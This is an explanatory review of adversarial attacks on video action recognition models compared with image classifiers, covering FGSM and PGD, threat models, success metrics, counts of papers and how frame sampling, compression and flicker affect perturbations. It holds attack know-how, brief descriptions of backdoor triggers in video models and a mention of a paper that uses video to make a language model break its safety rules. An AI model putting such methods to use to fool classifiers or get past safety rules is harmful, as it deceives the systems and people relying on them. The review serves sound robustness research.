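# Adversarial attacks on video action recognition compared with image classifiers: how much research exists and where it is thin

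## Action recognition and adversarial examples: the background

Action recognition is the task of giving a short video one label from a fixed list of human actions, such as archery or brushing teeth. Neural networks now do this well, but, like networks that classify still images, they can be fooled by small, carefully computed changes to the pixel values. The network then gives a wrong label, while a person watching the video would still name the action correctly. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the pattern added to it is called the perturbation. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for images since 2013, but work on video started later. Wei, Zhu and Su knew of no earlier attempt when they attacked an action recognition model in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018).

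### From a video file to a label

*UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes a collection of 13,320 YouTube videos showing 101 actions. File names such as `v_ApplyEyeMakeup_g03_c04.avi` give the action, the group and the video's number within the group. Videos in a group share features such as the background or the person. Every video runs at 25 frames a second and measures 320 × 240 pixels. The average length is 7.21 seconds, so a model has to assign a single label to about 180 frames in a typical video.

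Most video classifiers take a fixed number of frames at once, called a clip. (Soomro and colleagues use "clip" for a whole video, hence the "c" in the file name.) *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D, a network that takes 16 frames. On UCF101, Tran and colleagues shrank each frame to 128 × 171 pixels, cut the videos into consecutive 16-frame clips and trained on random crops of 112 × 112 pixels. Each clip lasts 0.64 seconds, and a makeup video of average length yields eleven. With three colour values per pixel, a cropped clip contains 602,112 numbers, which the network turns into one score for each of the 101 actions.

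The clip scores are usually averaged to give one label for the video. Suppose the network scores three clips of the makeup video and gives Apply Eye Makeup 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and Apply Lipstick 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The middle clip alone would be labelled Apply Lipstick, but the averages are 0.57 and 0.33, so the video keeps its correct label. The number of clips or frames averaged varies. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) says that networks that process whole clips commonly use ten evenly spaced clips with three crops each, while networks that process single frames commonly use 25 frames with ten crops each. To change the video's label, an attacker has to change which class has the highest average, and flipping the label of one clip may not be enough.

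How much a model relies on movement depends on the dataset. Zhu and colleagues call UCF101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 scene-focused because a single frame is often enough to identify the action. For example, a model that detects a bicycle can guess "riding a bike". HMDB-51 has 51 actions, mostly from films, and Kinetics-400 has 400 actions in YouTube videos of about ten seconds. Jester, which is also used in attack papers, shows people making hand gestures at a camera, and two of its labels can differ only in the direction of the movement.

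### The models under attack

The models differ mainly in how they handle time. The simplest option is to run an image network on every frame and pool the results, but Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, point out that this cannot distinguish opening a door from closing one. Adding a recurrent network fixes that in principle. The image network turns each frame into a list of features, and the recurrent network (often an LSTM, which updates an internal memory at every step) processes the lists in order. Wei and colleagues attacked this design, and in one of their examples the model classifies a video of a baby crawling as Playing Basketball.

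Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, used a separate network for motion. One network classifies a single frame. The other uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves horizontally and vertically between two frames. Its input is ten consecutive flow fields, each with a horizontal and a vertical channel, for 20 channels in total. The final scores are either the average of the two networks' scores or the output of a small classifier trained on both. In Carreira and Zisserman's version, accuracy on UCF101 was 83.6% with frames alone, 85.6% with flow alone, and 91.2% with both.

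3D convolution does not need a separate optical flow step. An ordinary image filter slides over height and width, while a 3D filter also slides over time and produces output that keeps a time axis. In C3D, each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three successive frames. These networks have many parameters and are hard to train from scratch. Carreira and Zisserman avoided this problem in their model I3D by starting from a trained image network. They copied each 2D filter N times along the time axis and divided the weights by N, so that a video of one repeated image produces the same responses as the image did in the original network. I3D therefore starts with an image classifier's weights, which gives some reason to expect that attacks on images carry over. On Kinetics-400, Carreira and Zisserman measured 63.3% accuracy for an image network with an LSTM, 56.1% for a variant of C3D, 65.6% for a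 two-stream network and 74.2% for two I3D networks, one on frames and one on flow.

Video transformers are the newest family. TimeSformer, introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021), cuts each frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and combines them by attention, a learned weighting of how much each patch contributes to the representation of another. One variant applies attention first between patches at the same position in different frames, then between patches within one frame. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) assembles 30 video classifiers for testing under attack, many of them transformers. The list also includes C3D and I3D, but not the recurrent design that Wei and colleagues attacked in 2018.

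### Adversarial examples in images

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They got the image classifier AlexNet to label a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich" by making changes too small to notice. They also found that an image made to fool one network often fooled another, even one with a different architecture or different training data.

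Solving an optimisation problem for every image was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It uses the loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low score. The gradient of J shows, for each pixel value, which direction of change makes the loss rise. FGSM keeps only the direction and moves every value by the same amount ε:

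x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The amount ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel values.

A classifier with three pixels illustrates the mechanism. Let the score be 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, where a positive score means eye makeup and a negative one lipstick, and let the pixels be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the label is eye makeup. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the score by decreasing the first and third pixels and increasing the second. With ε = 0.03, slightly under 8/255, the pixels become 0.57, 0.53 and 0.37, and the score becomes 1.14 − 1.59 + 0.37 = −0.08, which changes the label to lipstick. Each pixel moved by only 3% of its range, but all three changes lowered the score, by a total of 0.03 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.18.

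Random changes of the same size are much less effective. Of the eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.03, only two flip the label, and the gap widens as inputs get larger. Goodfellow and colleagues show that changing n inputs by ε each, with weights of average size m, produces a worst-case shift of εmn. Random changes mostly cancel out, typically producing a shift of around εm√n if the weights are of similar size. The worst-case shift is then about √n times as large, or about 776 times for the 602,112 numbers in a C3D clip.

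For a linear model, FGSM is exact, so no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. (That budget would be huge for a photograph, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them.) A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their explanation was that deep networks also behave almost linearly. This explanation has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. FGSM therefore works on deep networks, but near-linearity is at best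 part of the reason.

Where a network bends, the gradient at the starting image soon becomes a poor guide. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps of size α instead, recomputed the gradient after each one, and clipped every pixel value back to within ε of the original:

x′₀ = x,  x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y)))

In the three-pixel example, three steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.03 did, because the gradient of a linear score never changes. Repeating the step helps on a real network, where the gradient does change. Kurakin and colleagues tested both versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard image classification dataset. One-step FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at a budget of 2/255, and the iterated version lowered it further at every budget below 48/255. Researchers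 call the iterated version I-FGSM or the basic iterative method. PGD, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same procedure, usually with a random starting point inside the budget.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing the gradient requires the model's internal parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. White-box attacks measure how badly a model can fail, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider without access to those parameters could do.

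In a query-based attack, an outsider submits trial inputs and learns from the outputs. In the three-pixel example, an attacker who raises the first pixel by 0.01 and sees the score rise from 0.10 to 0.12 has learned that its weight is 2, and two more trials reveal the rest of the gradient. The same procedure on a C3D clip would take 602,112 trials for one gradient, so practical attacks have to use fewer. The attack is harder still if the system returns only the winning label.

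A transfer attack does not need to query the target model. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and relies on Szegedy and colleagues' finding that an example that fools one network often fools another. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this on an image classification phone app whose model they could not access. The app recognised a printed photo of a washing machine but not the adversarial versions of it.

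An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and steps in the direction that lowers it. The distinction matters most when some of the labels are similar. Kurakin and colleagues noted that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, so they also targeted the label the model rated least likely. Turning Apply Eye Makeup into Apply Lipstick is probably easy in the same way, so turning it into Archery would be a stronger result.

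All of these attacks can target one input or many. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed in advance, that fools the model on many inputs. Wei and colleagues compute theirs by raising the average loss over a set of training videos, whereas an ordinary attack raises the loss on one video. The attacker can then add the pattern to a new video without further computation.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

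Most results in this literature come as one of two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked videos on which the attack reached its goal, and Plinskiy and colleagues, like many others, count it only over videos that the model first got right. Robust accuracy is the share of all test videos that the model still labels correctly under attack. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Here is an invented case in which the same untargeted attack runs against two models on 100 videos:

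| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Correct labels that the attack flips | 54 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 54/90 = 60% | 30/60 = 50% |
| Correct under attack | 36 | 30 |
| Robust accuracy | 36% | 30% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate, but Model A has the higher robust accuracy. Someone choosing a model to use would want A because it gives more correct answers even under attack. A's advantage comes entirely from its higher accuracy before the attack. For an untargeted attack that leaves wrong labels wrong, robust accuracy is the accuracy before the attack multiplied by one minus the success rate. The same reversal happens with real models. Plinskiy and colleagues found that attacks succeeded on 60.66% of videos against ONE-PEACE and 66.02% against VideoMAEv2, yet VideoMAEv2 had slightly higher robust accuracy, 28.59% against 27.96%.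 This is because VideoMAEv2 was more accurate without an attack, at 84.12% compared with 71.09% for ONE-PEACE.

Success rate and robust accuracy differ even more under a targeted attack. If only 9 of the 54 flipped videos in Model A's column got the attacker's chosen label, the success rate would be 10%, while robust accuracy would stay at 36%. A low targeted success rate therefore doesn't show that the model's labels are reliable.

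Some papers report a fooling rate, which Wei and colleagues define as the percentage of adversarial videos that the model misclassifies. This definition leaves open whether videos the model already misclassified before the attack count. If they do, the invented attack has a fooling rate of 64% on Model A and 70% on Model B, and A is ahead again. Before comparing success rates from two papers, one has to check which denominator each paper used.

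## How many papers there are: counts and surveys

There are well over ten thousand papers on adversarial examples, and very few of them are about video classifiers. The usual source for the size of the field is computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their work. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. Waseda's continuation had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, for a total of 16,503.

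The continuation grew by about 240 papers a month, compared with roughly 180 a month for Carlini's list between late 2019 and 2025. Some of the difference may be because a trained classifier now selects the papers.

### How the continuation selects papers

The classifier uses TF-IDF to weight each word in a paper's description, giving high weights to words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere. A logistic regression then turns the weights into a probability that the paper belongs on the list. The group at Waseda University trained the classifier on Carlini's 13,697 entries and shows every paper that scores at least 40%.

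The classifier's reported AUC is 0.998 on papers held out from training, meaning that it scores a random relevant paper above a random irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. The share of listed papers that are relevant can be much lower, because arXiv has far more papers on other subjects. Suppose 20,000 papers appear in a month, 200 of them about adversarial examples, and the classifier lists all 200 along with 0.3% of the rest. About 59 of the 259 listed papers, nearly a quarter, would then be irrelevant.

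Some entries look like mistakes. One is about denial-of-service attacks on web delivery networks, and another is about bandit algorithms, where "adversarial" has a different meaning. The total also depends a lot on the threshold. Of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, 55 score below 50%, and only 40 score 90% or more.

The total also includes papers that are not about images. Roughly 100 of the August titles concern language models or systems built on them, such as chatbots, software agents and models that answer questions about pictures. Dividing the number of video papers by 2,806 would therefore make video research look scarcer relative to image research than it is. It would be fairer to compare the number of titles on video classifiers with the number on image classifiers.

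### Video and image titles, March to August 2026

Of the 2,806 titles, 1,571 are from March to August 2026. The table counts a title as video classification if it concerns attacking or defending a model that labels ordinary video, including action recognition. It counts a title as image classification if it mentions classifying or recognising still images, or mentions convolutional networks or vision transformers, the two standard kinds of image network.

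| Subject of the title | Number of titles |
|---|---|
| Classifying ordinary video, including action recognition | 0 |
| Action recognition from skeleton data | 1 |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 1 |
| "Spatio-temporal" networks, type of data not stated | 1 |
| Removing objects from video-based perception | 1 |
| Tracking objects | 4 |
| Video-language models | 2 |
| Generating video | 9 |
| Classifying images | 25 to 30 |

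The image figure is a range because about five of the titles mention image classification but not attacks or robustness, such as one on explaining a classifier's decisions. It is also an undercount, because perhaps 125 more titles are about adversarial examples in general and name no type of data, and researchers usually test such methods on images. The comparison is therefore 0 video papers to 25–30 image papers under the narrow rule, or 0 to about 150 if the general papers count as image papers.

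Video classifiers could plausibly be the subject of as many as one title in 520, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none among 1,571. That rate would give three video titles in six months, so a cautious estimate is that image titles outnumber video titles by at least eight to one, or fifty to one with the general papers included. At the same rate, the whole continuation would contain about five video titles if the earlier months were similar.

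Three of the titles come close to the subject. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, by Chang, Zhou and colleagues, is about action recognition, but the model's input is the positions of a person's joints. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, by Gu, Shao and colleagues, is about a video classifier, but one that tells real footage from fake rather than one action from another. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, by Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, may involve video classification, since a spatio-temporal network may well take video as input. Even with all three counted, image titles would still outnumber video titles by eight or ten to one.

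Two other related papers fall further outside the topic. In one, You, Jiang and colleagues attack networks that estimate optical flow, which two-stream action recognition models use as input. The attack targets the flow estimate and involves no action label. In the other, Singha, Bi and colleagues defend radar-based recognition of human activity against an attack that changes training labels.

Video generation is the largest group, with nine titles. Five are about protecting pictures or videos from being used by a generator, for example by altering a photo so that an image-to-video model cannot animate it properly. The other four are about getting a generator to produce forbidden content, or preventing that. None of the nine shows how easily a model can be made to mistake one action for another. The two video-language titles don't address this either. Kang, Sun and colleagues use video to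 get a language model to break its safety rules, and Song, Cao and colleagues try to find out which videos were in a model's training data.

Researchers who work on attacks still wrote about video in these six months, but they wrote mostly about video generation, object tracking and video-language models, and hardly at all about video classification. Classification may have become less popular as a target, but six months of titles can't show whether it was ever popular.

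### What a count of titles misses

The count most obviously omits papers that test an attack on both images and videos but mention neither in the title. Some of the 125 or so general papers may do this. The count may also miss relevant papers that scored below 40%, although the classifier does not seem to have trouble with the subject, since it gave the skeleton paper 97%. The list covers only arXiv, so it excludes papers that appeared only in a journal or at a conference.

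When the numbers are this small, publication dates also affect the count. Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark for attacks on video classifiers came out in October 2026, a month after the continuation's last update, so the count was zero instead of one.

The six-month count also measures how much researchers are publishing now, and most of the video papers discussed below are older. If they are in either list, it would be Carlini's original one. For scale, 100 papers on video classifiers would make up 0.7% of its 13,697 entries.

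### How the claim that video is understudied has changed

Authors have been saying since 2018 that there is too little work on video, but they have not always meant the same thing. Most of these statements come from papers that go on to fill the gap they describe, so their authors have a reason to make the gap sound large.

Wei, Zhu and Su wrote in 2018 that adversarial examples for video were "never explored". This seems to be true of small, computed perturbations, but Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) had already attacked a video-labelling system in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*. They inserted an unrelated image into videos once every two seconds, and Google's service labelled the videos as if they showed only that image. Their attack replaced whole frames instead of making small changes to the existing ones.

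Two more papers followed within months: *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) and *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2018). The next year, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered attackers who can only query the model.

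At the end of 2020, a survey of action recognition by Zhu, Li and colleagues described the work on attacking video models as limited. Its first author, Yi Zhu, knew the area from co-writing one of the attacks, *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). "Limited" was a fair description of the number of papers, but it understated their range. They already included attacks with full access to the model, attacks with query access, and at least one method for detecting adversarial frames, *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019).

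In 2022 Gupta and colleagues described a narrower gap, calling hard-label attacks underexplored. These attacks query a model that returns only its winning label. Their assessment fits the earlier query-based attacks on video, which mostly needed more information than the label. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), for instance, Zhipeng Wei, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker also sees the winning label's probability.

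By 2024 the complaint had become that attacks on video had been broadly studied but defences had not. Probably no one would have said in 2018 that the attacks had been broadly studied. Some defences did exist before 2024, including *AdvIT* and Lo and Patel's *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), which trained a video classifier to withstand several types of attack. But a handful of defences is a weak basis for saying that any one of them works, since each needs testing by people who are trying to break it.

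The gap named in 2025 was research on transfer attacks, where "few" is again more accurate than "none". Zhipeng Wei and colleagues published two papers in 2021, one on transfer between video models and one on using image models to attack video models. Most of the early papers on video studied attackers who could either read the target model's parameters or query it many times, so the shortage of transfer research limits what is known about attackers who can do neither.

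Plinskiy and colleagues complained in October 2026 that the field had no common benchmark. Researchers had often used the same datasets, such as UCF101, and some of the same models, such as C3D, but that does not make their results comparable if they chose different videos, attack budgets and success measures. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi and colleagues, 2021) had provided a common benchmark for accidental damage, such as noise and compression, but it was not designed to measure what a deliberate attacker could do.

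The early statements were about whether video classifiers could be attacked at all. Researchers now take for granted that they can, and say that evidence is missing about particular kinds of attacker, about defences, and about how results from different papers compare. The few papers that exist are spread over many combinations of attacker, model and dataset, so a given question may have only two or three. A mistake in one of those might not come to light, though it probably would if there were a hundred papers on the same question.

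### Surveys

Seven of the 1,571 papers from March to August 2026 are called surveys in their titles, and none of the seven is about video classifiers. Their subjects include attacks that slow down vision transformers, attacks on multimodal language models, the safety of robots and other embodied systems, and trustworthy AI in finance. A survey about video classifiers could still exist from another period or outside arXiv.

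Zhu, Li and colleagues' 2020 survey reviews action recognition in general and covers adversarial attacks in about a paragraph. That was probably reasonable given how few papers on attacks existed at the time, but a paragraph is too short to compare the papers' methods or results.

There is now enough research on images for a single type of attack to have its own review. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues posted a review and benchmark of transfer attacks on image classifiers, which Waseda University lists. In 2025, transfer attacks on video were still described as understudied.

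### Skeleton-based recognition and backdoors

Two neighbouring subjects have small literatures of their own, and including them would make research on video classifiers look larger than it is.

The first is skeleton-based action recognition, in which the model receives the coordinates of a person's joints over time instead of pixels. An attacker moves the joints slightly and has to keep the body and its motion looking natural. Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019) published an early attack, *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, and Diao and colleagues (2021) followed with *BASAR*, which doesn't require access to the model's parameters. A rough estimate is a few dozen papers on skeleton attacks in all. The paper by Chang, Zhou and colleagues shows that work continues, and with it these six months have one more title on skeletons than on ordinary video.

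The second is backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding altered videos to the training data. The trained model classifies videos normally unless they contain a certain pattern, the trigger, in which case it gives the label the attacker wants. Adversarial examples don't require access to the training data, so little can be inferred about one kind of attack from results on the other. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) brought backdoors to video in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, and Hammoud and colleagues (2023) examined them for action recognition with both pictures and sound in *Look, Listen, and Attack*.

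The literature on backdoors in video classifiers is probably the smaller of the two, at around ten papers. Backdoors are a popular subject elsewhere, and 19 of the 226 titles for August 2026 contain the word. Those papers cover language models, speech, object detection and many other subjects, but no title from March to August is about a backdoor in a video classifier.

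## How attacking a video differs from attacking an image

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Research on images mostly uses a simple one in which the attacker has a single picture, may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and wants a wrong label. Plinskiy and colleagues use the same limit for video and describe it as standard. But a clip has more pixel values to change than a picture, viewers see the changes one after another, and the model may never process some of the altered frames.

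### One budget, three input sizes

An image classifier commonly takes a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A C3D clip has 602,112 values, only four times as many, because its 16 frames measure 112 × 112 pixels. The version of I3D that Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) attacked in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* takes 90 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, or 13,547,520 values.

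Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) write in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* that videos often have about 100 times as many dimensions as images. This is about right for I3D inputs. For C3D inputs, it holds only in comparison with tiny images, such as the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each.

The 8/255 budget limits the change to each value separately. Many papers also report the L2 size of a perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all n values change by 8/255, the L2 size is (8/255) × √n.

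| Input | Values | Largest L2 size at 8/255 | Change per value if the L2 size is 12.2, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 8/255 |
| C3D clip | 602,112 | 24.3 | 4/255 |
| I3D clip, 90 frames | 13,547,520 | 115.5 | 0.84/255 |

An L2 limit of 12.2 lets an attacker change every value in an image by eight steps on the 0–255 scale. Spread evenly over the I3D clip, the same limit allows a change of less than one step per value, which an ordinary 8-bit video file can't store exactly. The attacker could also use the whole limit on one frame, changing each of its values by eight steps and leaving the other 89 frames unchanged. The two resulting videos would look quite different, even though the changes made to them have the same L2 size.

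Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, let the L2 limit grow with √n. This keeps the ratio of picture to noise constant, which they suggest could match a constant threshold of human perception. By their rule, the three sizes in the third column are equivalent. That seems reasonable for pictures of the same scene at different resolutions, but less convincing for extra frames, because people notice changes from one frame to the next and neither measure accounts for the order of the frames.

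### Whether more inputs make a model easier to fool

An attacker can shift a linear model's score by at most the budget ε times the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values). Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this as εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of weights. If m stays the same, the maximum shift grows in proportion to n, so an attacker could move the score of an I3D clip 90 times as far as that of an image.

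But m and the score can both change when frames are added. In the earlier three-pixel example, the attack shifted a score of 0.1 by 0.18. If the same classifier is applied to a video of two identical frames and adds their scores, the L1 norm of its weights doubles. The attack then shifts the score by 0.36, but the score itself has doubled to 0.2. If the classifier averages the scores instead, each weight is halved, and the score and the shift are the same as for one image. In both cases the shift is still 1.8 times the score, so the attack is exactly as strong as it was on one image.

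Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the linear argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and at 200 × 200, which is 51 times as many pixels. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.164 and 0.155, so the large images were hardly easier to attack.

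Real video models commonly average clip or frame scores. I3D's filters start training with the same L1 norm as the image filters they were copied from, but training changes the weights, so the finished model may behave differently.

Networks that start from random weights seem to become more vulnerable as the number of inputs, n, grows, though more slowly than n. Standard initialisation makes the typical weight shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the total shift across n inputs grows as √n. That would make it twice as large for a C3D clip as for an image, and 9.5 times as large for the I3D clip. The proof, by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, doesn't cover networks with residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip a layer), which many video models have. To test the prediction, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels,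 and trained a network for each size. Vulnerability still grew with √n after training. Adversarial training strong enough to remove the effect had also started to reduce accuracy.

Copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) started from high-resolution pictures and shrank them to between 64 and 400 pixels a side in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. The largest version has 39 times as many values as the smallest. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool the model on 90% of images. For the most robust models, this fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures, which the models classified by generator. Under the √n rule, it would fall by a factor of 39 if the scores stayed the same size. Targeted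 attacks also became easier, and the extra change they needed over untargeted attacks shrank.

The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks. One of its results suggests that the number of network inputs isn't the whole explanation. A network built on the image model CLIP first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, yet the change needed to fool the undefended network on food photographs still fell 6.5-fold.

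Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that almost every image in a class has an adversarial example nearby if the class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images. But they argue that the main cause of vulnerability is how the data are distributed, not the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes become so concentrated as resolution rises that the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic perturbation sizes. Videos may well be even more concentrated, since each frame nearly repeats the one before.

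These experiments all increase height and width, whereas a video adds frames, which may also give the model more evidence of the correct action. To test whether video models are more fragile, researchers would need to train one architecture on the same videos with different numbers of frames and compare the smallest changes that fool each version. Comparing an ordinary image classifier with C3D doesn't answer the question, because the dataset, labels and architecture also differ.

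### Which frames to alter, and how

Someone attacking a video has to decide which frames to alter and whether the perturbation can change from frame to frame. These decisions determine how many values the attacker has to find.

| Pattern | C3D clip | I3D clip, 90 frames |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change for every value | 602,112 | 13,547,520 |
| One pattern repeated on every frame | 37,632 | 150,528 |
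| One colour shift per frame | 48 | 270 |

Pony and colleagues apply one colour shift to each frame. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Neupane and colleagues (2018) found that a single repeated pattern works on some videos but not all. Other attacks, such as the sparse perturbations of Wei, Zhu and Su, leave most frames unchanged. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) train one agent to choose the frames and another to choose the patches within them.

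Describing the pattern with fewer numbers makes the search easier, which helps most when the attacker has to learn by querying the model. But with the same limit on how much each value can change, the best restricted pattern can't do better than the best unrestricted one. If a restricted attack fails, a less restricted one might have succeeded.

### Between the altered frames and the label

A video model may skip the frames an attacker alters. An average UCF101 video has about 180 frames, so if a network reads only 25 of them, an attacker who alters one frame at random has a 14% chance of altering one that the network reads. An attacker who knows the sampling rule needs to alter only those 25 frames, while one who doesn't may have to alter the whole video. Plinskiy and colleagues use a fixed rule so that others can reproduce their results, but an outsider attacking a real system may not know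 its rule.

The model then combines the scores of the clips it does process. Suppose it averages ten clips, each scoring 0.7 for Apply Eye Makeup and 0.2 for Apply Lipstick, and the attack changes a clip's scores to 0.1 and 0.8. With four clips attacked, the averages are 0.46 and 0.44, and the video keeps its correct label. Attacking a fifth clip changes the label, because the averages become 0.40 and 0.50. A moderation system might instead flag a video if any one clip looks violent, so an attacker trying to avoid the flag would have to alter every violent clip.

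Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that a model's robustness depends more on how it combines evidence across frames than on whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. This is plausible, but the 19 models they compare also differ in their training and in their accuracy on unaltered videos.

Compression can weaken the perturbation before it reaches the model. JPEG compresses each frame separately, whereas a typical video codec stores an occasional complete frame and records the others as differences from neighbouring frames. The codec rounds those differences, which is likely to do the most damage to faint detail that changes from frame to frame.

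Averaging neighbouring frames has a similar effect and is easier to calculate. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers a pixel's value by eight steps from one frame to the next. Averaging each frame with the next one cancels the perturbation, and a five-frame average leaves only 1.6 steps. If the perturbation instead adds the same eight steps to every frame, neither average changes it. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) defines a retention rate that is close to 0 if an operation like this erases the perturbation and close to 1 if it has little effect. The rate measures how far the perturbation still moves an encoder's representation of the video, so a high rate doesn't guarantee a wrong label.

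Some tests of whether perturbations survive processing are much harder than others. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025), which attacks models that describe videos in words, reports that its perturbations survived conversion from AVI to MKV. The conversion used FFV1, a lossless codec, so it should have removed almost nothing. Shrinking the frames from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 pixels was a harder test, and the attack remained effective when its optimisation included the resizing. *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) measures how JPEG and two video codecs affect accuracy on ordinary videos, but not whether they remove an attack.

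### What a viewer would notice

A change that is invisible in a still frame can show up as flicker when the video plays. Suppose an attacker brightens every odd frame by eight steps and darkens every even frame by eight. In a still, this looks like a slightly different exposure, and the viewer has nothing to compare it with. During playback, the brightness jumps by 16 steps between frames. At 25 frames a second, the flicker repeats 12.5 times a second, which is slow enough for people to see. Brightening every frame by eight steps changes each value by the same amount and has the same L2 size, but it doesn't cause flicker.

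Pony and colleagues therefore measure thickness, which is the average size of the change, and roughness, which is the average difference between the changes to consecutive frames. Both are expressed as percentages of the pixel range. The alternating pattern has a thickness of 3.1% and a roughness of 6.3%, while constant brightening has the same thickness and no roughness.

The researchers compared two successful attacks on a juggling video that they had picked because it was hard to attack. The first had a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%, and the second had a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They found the second, smoother attack less noticeable, even though its changes were two and a half times as large. This is their own judgement of one video, but it suggests that the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how visible it is.

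A detailed pattern that stays the same on every frame avoids flicker, but it may look like dirt on the lens when the scene moves. Varying the pattern may also help some attacks. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) pushes apart the model's internal representations of neighbouring frames, on the hypothesis that this helps an attack transfer to other models. This part of the attack may not make the pixels flicker, but it doesn't discourage flicker either.

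Software can look for perturbations too, and a longer video gives it more frames to examine. *USAD* (2026) introduces a detector that compares a set of suspect frames with clean ones. With 40 frames from each video, it detected 81.5% of attacked videos and raised no false alarms. The test covered only two UCF101 classes, Apply Eye Makeup and Apply Lipstick, and the detector had clean frames of the same action for comparison.

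### What the attacker knows, and how much time there is

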